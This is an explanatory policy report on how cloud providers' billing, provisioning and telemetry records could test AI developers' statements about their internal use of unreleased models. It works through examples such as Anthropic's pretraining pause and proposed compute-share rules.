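# Cloud providers' records as a check on how AI developers use their own models

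## How AI developers rent computing power and what records that leaves

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sell access to some of those models and also use them internally to write software, analyse experiments and help build the next model. Sometimes they use versions that no customer has seen. When a developer makes a statement about how it uses an unreleased model, another firm often holds evidence on the point. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, which own large numbers of machines and charge others to use them, and these providers have to keep records in order to bill.

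AI developers use computing power for training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, the trained model takes an input and computes an answer. Both run on accelerators, chips designed for this arithmetic, and a large developer uses hundreds of thousands of them. External inference answers the developer's customers. Internal use means the developer runs its own models for its own work, and most of this is also inference. A model that helps one of the developer's engineers fix a bug does much the same computation as one that helps a paying customer.

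*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. When a model is released, users report on it, outside researchers study it, journalists cover it and competitors scrutinise it, whatever the developer chooses to disclose. A model that only employees use gets none of this attention. For example, the public heard that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code from the company's chief executive. Yet *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems are likely to be deployed internally first.

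Laws and proposals have so far mostly asked developers to disclose more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer should reveal about an internal model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either law. These measures produce more self-reporting, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes as unreliable where companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts.

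### Who operates the machines

A developer can obtain computing power in several ways, and each divides the work differently between the developer and the provider.

The simplest way to rent computing power is on demand. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out machines by the second with no commitment, according to its price guide, *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*. The provider owns, houses and repairs the hardware, and the customer decides what software to run on it. On-demand rental suits short or unpredictable work, but a developer that needs tens of thousands of accelerators at once cannot count on that many being available.

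Large developers reserve computing power in advance. AWS sells one-year and three-year commitments, as well as blocks of capacity for customers who want a whole cluster of accelerators. Negotiated contracts run longer. Ludlow's *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI would pay the cloud provider CoreWeave up to $4 billion through 2029, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) describes a multiyear contract for building and deploying Anthropic's models. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, CoreWeave supplies the equipment and the people who maintain it, while OpenAI is "solely responsible" for everything it installs and runs there. The service is "bare metal", meaning that OpenAI gets whole physical machines and manages their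 software itself.

Some reservations fill an entire site. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses them. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts the site at 824 megawatts and the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 accelerators in November 2026. Oracle does not operate the building, so Oracle and the building's operator may each hold part of the record. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment for Anthropic's use.

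A site with a single user can still run more than one kind of work. Amazon says Anthropic both trains its Claude models and serves them to customers on Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites that includes New Carlisle. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference in October 2025. But Anthropic's own staff also use Claude through inference, so a total for inference does not show how much of it was internal.

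Under a managed service, the provider runs the model as well as the machines. On Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from many developers, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the necessary software into accounts that AWS alone operates. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for the service, the developer has no access to those accounts, their logs or the customers' prompts. The provider holds detailed records of use and the developer does not, which is almost the reverse of bare metal. But the traffic comes from the provider's customers, so these records are mainly useful for measuring external inference.

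Finally, a developer can own its data centre. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre by power, at 1,246 megawatts, and Meta's Prometheus as the fourth largest. The operator of such a data centre still meters power and assigns machines to teams, but it is the same company whose statement someone wants to check, or part of the same group. Google is a mixed case because it develops models and also owns one of the largest clouds.

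### From contract to invoice

Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 accelerators and uses them to run an unreleased model as a coding assistant for its own engineers. CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta show roughly at what points a provider would create a record.

The first document is the order form, which specifies the service, the type and number of machines, and the rate. Under the OpenAI agreement, an affiliate of the customer can also sign an order form, so the form may name a related company. The form need not state what the machines are for. CoreWeave permits use for OpenAI's "business operations", which expressly include serving OpenAI's customers and would equally cover an internal coding assistant.

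The provider then installs the machines, tests them and hands them over. The delivery date matters because the customer will not want to pay for machines it cannot yet use. On 10 September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts, had "been delivered to the customer". Oracle gave no date for the other two, so Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and the pace of earlier construction that they were running by 1 November. A checker with Oracle's delivery records could look up the day each was delivered.

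The provider then assigns specific machines to the developer's account and logs which ones, where they are and when the assignment began. Once the developer's engineers load the model, the provider can see much less. CoreWeave, for example, is not allowed to access the data that OpenAI puts on the machines unless the law requires it. The provider normally does not see the model's name, the prompts or which employee is using the model.

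While the assistant runs, the provider measures the equipment. The contract determines how much of that data it may keep, and CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta differ. The OpenAI agreement limits CoreWeave to statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation, and forbids any that would reveal OpenAI's confidential information. The looser *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics about it, though any statistics CoreWeave uses for its own business must not identify Meta. A checker who has seen one contract therefore should not assume that the provider keeps the same data on its other customers, or that other providers do.

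CoreWeave and OpenAI also agreed to set up a ticketing process for repairs, so a failed machine leaves a fault report and a record of the repair. OpenAI owes no fees for some kinds of interrupted service, which gives both firms a reason to record accurately when outages start and end.

Finally, the provider invoices the developer. Reserved machines are charged at the price on the order form, even if they sit idle. For on-demand use, CoreWeave bills Meta each month for the previous month's usage. The natural unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it was working. The 10,000 accelerators in the example come to 7.2 million accelerator-hours over a 30-day month. The developer's payment leaves another record, in some cases with an outside payment processor.

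Renting computing power leaves three kinds of records. Billing records are invoices and usage statements that show what capacity the provider charged for, at what price and when. Provisioning records are logs of which machines the provider assigned to which account, where and for how long. Telemetry consists of automatic measurements of running equipment, such as its power draw, chip load and network traffic.

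A simple formula shows how they fit together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of the computing power that each cloud customer receives, takes it from Heim and colleagues:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The chip model on the order form determines the peak speed, and provisioning and billing records show how many accelerators the customer had and for how long. Only utilisation, the fraction of the peak that the chips actually reached, has to be measured by telemetry or assumed. If each chip in the example can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the month's ceiling is about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The actual total is about 10<sup>25</sup> at 40% utilisation and half that at 20%, but the invoice for reserved machines is the same in both cases. Heim and colleagues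 call the available total a "compute budget", which the customer can use for one training run, for many small ones or for running a model. Billing and provisioning records are good evidence of the budget's size, but it is harder to establish how the developer used it.

### Why another firm's records can be better evidence

Auditors have long faced this problem. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, states in its audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. To check how much cash a company has, an auditor therefore writes to its bank.

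American courts normally exclude written statements by people who do not testify, but they admit routine business records. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a chapter on this rule of evidence, traces the exception to self-interest, since few businesses last long with inaccurate books. The rule's drafters cited systematic checking, the habits of precision that come from regular work, the business's own reliance on the records, and employees' duty to keep them accurately.

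A cloud provider loses money if it bills for too few accelerator-hours, and the customer has reason to complain if it bills for too many. The provider also creates the billing record each month, usually before anyone has asked how the developer uses its models, so neither side has had reason to adjust the record to support a particular answer. Heim and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that governments rely on compute providers as record keepers, judge that customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter billing data.

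The argument only holds for details that the firms have an incentive to check, though. Two firms with opposed interests in an invoice will check the quantity, time and price, but neither has much reason to care whether the word "research" on a line of the bill is true. Customers can often write such labels themselves, and a label they write is still a self-report even when it appears on the provider's invoice. AWS, for example, warns that whatever customers type into tags and name fields may end up in billing logs.

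If the checker gets invoices through the developer, which has an interest in the result, the developer could alter them or leave some out. Financial audits carry a similar risk. A PCAOB (2025) policy statement explains that the board's amended standard requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside electronic information that the audited company gives them, starting with where it came from. A copy sent directly by the provider is better if the provider is independent of the developer, but some providers are also large investors in their customers.

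### What the check depends on

Even accurate records will not support a conclusion unless they cover enough of the developer's computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the underlying method, compute accounting, in which a checker measures the total computing power used, adds up the declared uses and sees whether they account for nearly all of it. If they do, that rules out a large undeclared use only on the clusters that were counted. Anthropic, for example, uses capacity from both Amazon and CoreWeave, so a complete set of Amazon's records would not show what Anthropic ran at CoreWeave. A developer that wanted to hide some internal use could run it on machines the checker had not counted.

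The records must also be likely to look different if the developer's statement were false. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 accelerators and states that a tenth of their work is internal. The invoice does not support that statement, because it would be the same if the true share were half. However, utilisation data for March could refute a statement that the developer ran no models at a certain site that month.

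A checker also needs lawful access to the records. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI makes the terms of every order form confidential and bars CoreWeave from sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders without consent, except under a court order or other legal compulsion. CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file the agreement with the US securities regulator, and asterisks replace many of the commercial terms in the public version. A regulator that can compel disclosure, an auditor hired by the developer and a journalist would each be able to see different parts of the records.

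## Turning a developer's statement into something records can test

A developer might say that it makes "limited use" of an unreleased model for its own research. No provider's record could contradict this, because the statement doesn't specify dates, the amount of use or which machines were involved. The checker first has to get the developer to specify all three.

For example, the developer might agree to state that from 1 to 31 March, its staff and those of its affiliates used at most 5% of its accelerator-hours, across all sites, to run unreleased models. This version specifies the period, the unit, the limit and which companies are covered. Billing records from every provider would give the total number of accelerator-hours, but the number used for unreleased models would still have to come from the developer's own logs.

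The checker should then write down how each record would differ if the statement were false. Suppose the developer says its staff stopped using a model on 1 March. Chip load may hardly change on that date even if the statement is true, because the developer could load a different model onto the same machines within the hour. It is best to write the prediction before the records arrive, since someone who has already seen a dip in the data can usually think of a reason for it.

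*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer keep a log of all its computing. The log's columns include the type of work, the user, the type of chip, the time window, the chip-hours, the model and the data. One sample row is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Of these columns, a provider of bare metal normally has its own records only of the chips and the hours, and has to infer the type of work from telemetry.

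### Five kinds of statement

Statements about internal use can concern timing, quantity, which model the developer used, the absence of a use, or the developer's conduct.

A timing statement gives the date when something started or stopped, or will start or stop. Providers' records are already dated, so they can test a timing statement if the event changes what many machines are doing. Starting a big training run does this, but giving 50 engineers access to a new model probably does not.

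A quantity statement gives a total or a share. A provider can check a total, such as the accelerator-hours a developer rented in a quarter, almost directly. A share is harder to check because someone has to sort the hours by use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong about verifying AI agreements between hostile states, argues that figures such as the ratio of training to inference reveal little about whether a developer is following the rules, and proposes using evidence on individual jobs instead. Checking one company's public statement can require weaker proof than verifying a treaty between adversaries, but the objection still applies because a total for inference does not separate internal use from customers' use.

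Statements about which model the developer used are hard to test because the provider bills for machines, and a model is a file that the developer loads onto machines it has already rented. A new model and its predecessor can run on the same machines at much the same load, so the billing records may look the same for both.

An absence statement denies that something happened. One contrary record can refute it, but supporting it takes records from everywhere the event could have happened. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that an unpublished federal testing framework seemed to limit staff use of a developer's own frontier model while the government evaluates it. If a developer said it had complied, a provider could not tell whether staff had used that model or an older one. The provider could much more easily test a statement that a particular site ran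 no jobs during the evaluation.

Conduct statements concern how a developer behaves around its models, such as whether it monitors them and who approves their use. Monitoring uses computing power when another model reads the outputs, and Dean and Larsen give it its own category in their log. But this monitoring looks like any other inference to a provider.

### Anthropic's November 2026 commitments

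In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic, the company he runs, was taking voluntarily. Two of these steps concern when Anthropic trains and uses its models.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage that gives the delay as six weeks or more, "from November to January". The passage gives no exact dates, but it still supports a fairly definite prediction that no pretraining run for the next model will start on any of Anthropic's machines in November or December 2026.

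A provider could see a breach because a frontier pretraining run keeps a very large number of accelerators working in step for weeks, exchanging results over the network throughout. A run on 100,000 accelerators would use about 100 million accelerator-hours in six weeks. The invoice for reserved machines might not change, but the provider's telemetry would show a job of that size even if the provider didn't know which model it was for.

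The checker would have to agree with Anthropic in advance on how large a job counts, because the company did not stop its other research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time and computing power on post-training, the later stage in which a developer adjusts a pretrained model's behaviour. Post-training can also occupy many accelerators, so a very large job in December would need an explanation but would not by itself refute the statement. If no such job appeared at any provider, the statement would have strong support.

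Anthropic's statement also implies that it had planned to start in November, but provider records are poor evidence of a plan. If Anthropic had reserved a large block of machines from mid-November and then barely used it, the order form and the telemetry would suggest a change of plan. Otherwise, the evidence of a plan is inside the company, as is the evidence of Anthropic's motive. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported the motive as a wish to meet a higher safety standard, not a response to any incident.

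Anthropic's other commitment is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before applying it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes these terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and thinks the wait is far too short.

The promise lets Anthropic's staff use the new model for other work, such as safety research, during those 14 days, and keep using older models for capabilities research. A provider would therefore expect to see inference on Anthropic's machines whether or not the company kept its promise. Telemetry might show when training ended and the 14 days began, but the checker would also need to know which model each job ran and what the work was for.

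The purpose of the work is hard to establish even with full access to the company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition but accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that anyone checking such a wait would have to separate internal jobs from customers' jobs and account for all the developer's computing power. The checker would also have to make sure nobody was doing the research through the version sold to customers and passing the results back.

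Anthropic could make the wait easier to test by also promising to put each new model on a separate group of machines and leave them idle for 14 days. Telemetry could then show whether anyone had used the machines, though Anthropic would still have to show that no copy was running elsewhere. Staff would also lose two weeks of safety research on the new model.

The commitment that records can test may also be the less important one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. By the same modelling, a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. Amodei also wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps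 60 to 90 days at first. Providers would find a longer wait no easier to see, because the prohibited use would still look like permitted use.

Anthropic made a conduct statement at the same time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects. Payroll records and interviews could test this, but a cloud provider's records would not help.

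### The AI Futures Project's compute shares

Other proposals would limit how developers divide their computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests several rules the US government could impose. One would require a developer to use at least 70% of its computing power for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. An alternative would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The group offers these numbers as examples and expects to revise them.

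A developer that said it met the 70% floor would be making a quantity statement. Provider records can show the total compute and can sometimes disprove the claimed share, for instance if training alone used more than 30% of the total. They cannot confirm the share, because internal and external inference look so alike.

The result also depends on whether the developer counts accelerator-hours or the amount of computing done. Suppose it serves customers on 60,000 older chips and does research on 40,000 newer ones, each of which does 2.5 times as much work. External inference then accounts for 60% of accelerator-hours but only 37.5% of the computing. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit and publish the conversion ratios.

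The statement also has to specify whether a percentage is of all the developer's computing power or only the power in use. In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, 7% of the developer's computing power is idle. If that developer used 70% of its total to serve customers, that would be about 75% of the power in use. The statement has to specify the period as well. A developer that used all its computing power to serve customers for two months and 10% in the third would average 70% over the quarter, despite a month of almost entirely internal work. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would reveal such a month.

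The developer could reasonably count the machines that run managed services such as Amazon Bedrock in its total or leave them out. Including them would raise its external share even if its own staff did nothing differently.

Even genuine external inference can help a developer's research. An outside company could use the model to generate training data and sell it to the developer, or the developer could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy such data or train on those conversations. To the provider, either practice would look like ordinary customer traffic.

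Whether work counts toward the 25% share for safety research depends on its purpose, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capabilities research. It would therefore require the developer to publish its code and results, so that any capabilities research done with this share also benefits competitors. Outsiders could read the published work, but a provider's records would not connect it to particular machines. A developer could make that connection by doing all of this research on a separate cluster. Provisioning records would then show the cluster's size, and a checker could compare the hours the provider logged with the hours the published work accounts for.

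The nine-month rule is about which model the developer used, and provider records are of little use for checking that. They might help to date the end of a training run, and so establish when researchers are allowed to start using the model, but they would not show whether the researchers waited.

To enforce its proposals, the AI Futures Project would rely on third-party auditors with extensive access inside each company, not on cloud providers. The auditors would check that work labelled as external inference really was for customers. Under the nine-month rule, they would also examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the 70% share if the penalties for cheating were harsh. A provider could still help the auditors by giving them a total that the developer did not compile.

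Auditors inside the company would make mistakes as well. Dean and Larsen think that a developer under pressure to cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme, and that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. A developer that reported 71% against a floor of 70% would therefore not have shown convincingly that it met the floor.

### What the law obliges developers to disclose

Anthropic's commitments are voluntary, and the AI Futures Project's rules are only proposals. Laws that require developers to report on internal use mostly produce statements about risk and conduct, which are the hardest kinds to test against cloud providers' records.

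California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis describes the law's quarterly reports as confidential summaries of risk, without the underlying evaluation data. The law also attaches consequences to using a model "extensively" inside the company but does not define the word. If California set a threshold in accelerator-hours, provider records could at least show when a developer had too little capacity to reach it.

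New York's RAISE Act leaves the same word undefined. It adds a registration requirement, but Kwon and Casper note that this identifies the developers, not the systems they use internally. The act's scope is also limited to New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a law too, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

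A developer could meet these reporting duties without giving any figure that a provider could check. Dean and Larsen want misreporting to be punishable, so they suggest that developers include their compute disclosures in the safety framework they publish under SB 53. The disclosures would later move to documents that carry stronger liability, such as financial reports.

European Union law is less clear. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a system on the market or into service, but its definition of "putting into service" includes the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act may or may not cover a model doing everyday work inside the company. A developer that calls this work research can argue that it is exempt.

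The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly closes this gap. It commits signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, it requires detailed capability assessments only when a developer releases a model externally. For a model kept internal, high-level policy documents are enough. The company also decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

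Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit in Washington, wants a more specific federal duty, which it outlined in August. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research and how humans oversee it, and would report any material change within four business days. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI's disclosure framework would give the government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

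ARI wants these reports to centre on "auditable metrics", and whether a provider could help would depend on the metric. If developers reported the accelerator-hours they used for automated research, a checker could at least compare that figure with the total the providers billed. But the providers would have no relevant records if developers instead reported the fraction of their code that AI wrote.

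Provider records could also help to settle which companies the duty covers. ARI would apply it to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each accelerator can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them reach that number in about a month. Complete billing records could therefore show that a developer had rented too little computing capacity to qualify, but not that a developer with enough capacity had used it to train a single model.

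### Which statements provider records can test

Each verdict assumes that the checker has complete records from every provider, and that the developer has no data centres of its own.

| Statement | Kind | What the records should show if it is true | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rented no more than a stated number of accelerator-hours last quarter | Quantity | Invoices and machine assignments add up to that number or less | In full |
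| A named site ran no jobs in March | Absence | Power draw, chip load and network traffic stay at idle levels | In full |
| Anthropic does not start its next pretraining run before January 2027 | Timing | No training job of the agreed size starts in November or December | In full if no such job appears; in part if one does |
| Anthropic had planned to start that run in November | Timing | Possibly a block of machines reserved from November and little used | In part at best |
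| At least 70% of computing power goes to external inference | Quantity | Training and other identifiable internal work take up no more than 30% | In part: records can refute it but not confirm it |
| At least 25% goes to published safety research | Quantity | A separate cluster of the right size, if the developer sets one aside | In part with a separate cluster; otherwise not at all |
| Anthropic keeps each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days | Absence | Inference continues, as it would if the statement were false | Not at all, except for the date training ended |
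| Only models at least nine months old help with AI research | Which model | The same load as with a newer model | Not at all |
| Staff do not use a model while the government evaluates it | Absence | The same load as if they did | Not at all |
| A developer monitors all internal use of its models | Conduct | Some extra inference that looks like any other | Not at all |
| Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work | Conduct | Nothing | Not at all |

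## Finding every provider and judging its independence

Complete records from outside providers are hard to get. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI developer inside SpaceX, formerly called xAI) mostly use data centres that they or their parent companies run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything, but each has contracts with at least five firms and keeps signing new ones. So before asking for records, the checker has to list every place where the developer can run a model and find out who keeps records there.

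*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues that describes compute accounting, places this list within the wider task of checking that the declared uses of computing power are accurate, that the known data centres are doing nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Cloud records help most with undeclared use at known sites, because they give a total that the declared uses must add up to. They help much less with the accuracy of declared uses, since a provider usually can't tell which model a job ran. Baker and colleagues would test accuracy in other ways, such as rerunning part of the declared work to see if it gives the same result. A provider's records can reveal a hidden site only if the checker thinks to ask that provider.

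The check can fail if it misses a single site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 280,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in total at the end of 2025. A checker using April's list of providers would have missed a site nearly a quarter of that size. If Anthropic had stated that unreleased models took up at most 5% of its accelerator-hours, work on those models at Colossus 1 alone could have exceeded the limit several times over, and the records from Amazon and Google would not have shown it.

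### Who rents from whom

Contract values are easy to find but are a poor measure of current use. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. These figures include contracts at their maximum value, though the buyer may not use them in full, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the US by April 2026. It was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

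Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that each developer was using. The table gives its central estimates, in H100 equivalents, and each developer's main known providers in late 2026.

| Developer | In use at the end of 2025 | Outside providers | Capacity run by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon; TensorWave and Cerebras under contract | Almost none so far |
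| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | SpaceX, which rents accelerators to Google | Nearly all |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Almost none so far |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | CoreWeave, Google, Nebius and reportedly Oracle | About nine-tenths at the end of 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Oracle, at least in 2024 | About nine-tenths at the end of 2025 |

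OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists another $38 billion over seven years with Amazon and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. A checker is more likely to overlook the specialist providers. In November, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Tom's Hardware reported a $10 billion deal with Cerebras, which makes its own chips, for 750 megawatts, almost as much as OpenAI's whole site at Abilene.

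The name Stargate does not identify a provider. It began as a venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, but Bloomberg says it is now a catch-all brand for OpenAI's data centre plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites under that name in April, and only Abilene was running.

Anthropic's providers are easier to trace because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended version lists minimum commitments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google. In April, Anthropic said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

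Anthropic's use of SpaceX's computing capacity has grown quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month in May. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had agreed on more capacity, which would bring the price to about $3.1 billion a month. The last of that capacity was due in December. A checker therefore has to list the providers for the exact period the developer's statement covers.

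Meta and SpaceX own most of the computing capacity their AI developers use. Meta also signed contracts in 2025 to rent capacity from other firms, worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and $3 billion with Nebius, another specialist cloud. Epoch AI thinks little or none of this rented capacity was running by the end of that year. SpaceX rents part of its Memphis capacity to Anthropic, Google and a startup called Reflection AI, and SpaceXAI uses the rest.

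### Completing the list

Cloud providers also rent from each other. CoreWeave's filings do not name its largest customer, which brought in 72% of its revenue in 2025, but Epoch AI is almost certain that it is Microsoft. If Microsoft ran some of OpenAI's work on machines rented from CoreWeave, CoreWeave would have the telemetry but would invoice Microsoft, so a search of CoreWeave's records for OpenAI would find nothing. A checker who also obtained Microsoft's records could easily count the same machines twice.

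Google is in the middle of a similar chain. It rents machines to Anthropic, and it agreed to rent 110,000 accelerators from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. The checker should ask each provider which machines it supplied to the developer under any name, and who owned them. Matching the answers by site and serial number would catch both kinds of error.

Anthropic can move work between providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to decide which jobs run on which chips across its cloud providers. If Anthropic's load at Amazon falls, the work may have moved to Google, so the checker needs records from every provider for the same dates.

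Managed services such as Amazon Bedrock belong on the list too, because a developer's staff could open an account and use the model like any other customer. Epoch AI estimates that such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet. Microsoft's service is easy to overlook because OpenAI does not pay for the machines.

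The developer's accounts can help show whether the list of providers is complete. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini. If the invoices from all known providers came to much less than that, a provider would probably be missing from the list. Even a gap small enough to look like a rounding error could pay for large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. A 1% gap would be $56 million, enough to rent about 13,000 H100s for the whole quarter at $2 an hour each.

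Some payments may also not correspond to any machines. Zinner reports that Anthropic generally has to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon.

Public filings alone are not enough for this comparison. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so the checker would need its private accounts. Providers' filings also vary in detail. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's two largest deals appear in Google's and Amazon's filings only as part of larger totals, while the smaller SpaceX deal has its own entry in SpaceX's prospectus.

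Finally, the checker should write to large providers that the developer did not name and ask whether they supply it or any of its affiliates. Five letters would cover most of the world's AI computing power, since Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. The rest is spread over many more owners, so written denials from these five would not rule out a specialist provider like TensorWave.

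### Data centres with no outside record keeper

When Google DeepMind runs an unreleased model in Google's data centres, Google keeps the only records of that use. Outsiders can estimate the size of Google's chip fleet much better than how Google divides it. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, likely between 4.3 and 5.9 million. Google's finance chief had said that about half its machine-learning capacity went to the cloud business. But that business also runs Gemini for companies, so Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of each half. It estimates that DeepMind's share of the whole fleet is between 32% and 67%. Separating DeepMind's internal use from its customers' use would be even harder.

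Meta presents the same problem because it also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements. Anthropic and SpaceXAI appear to share Colossus 2, so SpaceX's logs from that site are outside evidence for checking Anthropic's statements but in-house evidence for checking SpaceXAI's.

OpenAI and Anthropic are starting to lease data centres more directly. Anthropic began signing leases around the end of September 2026 under a programme called Anthropic Direct, and its rent will come to $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini says that other companies will obtain the land and power and manage the sites, so someone outside Anthropic should still have logs of the buildings and equipment, even though news reports describe the data centres as Anthropic's own.

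OpenAI's lease of a data center campus from SB Energy may leave less outside evidence. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the deal in August. As a landlord, SB Energy could say when it handed over each building and how much power it supplied. But if OpenAI installs and runs the machines itself, only OpenAI will know which team used them. SB Energy is also part of SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, so it is not a neutral source.

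Chip suppliers could say how many chips they shipped, to whom and when. Those figures would put an upper bound on a developer's capacity, though Epoch AI assumes that new chips take between six weeks and six months to start running. Nvidia often sells to a cloud or a server maker and may not know who ends up using the chips, but it knows something about the biggest users. Its annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this company to be OpenAI. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, so Broadcom could help to establish how many there are.

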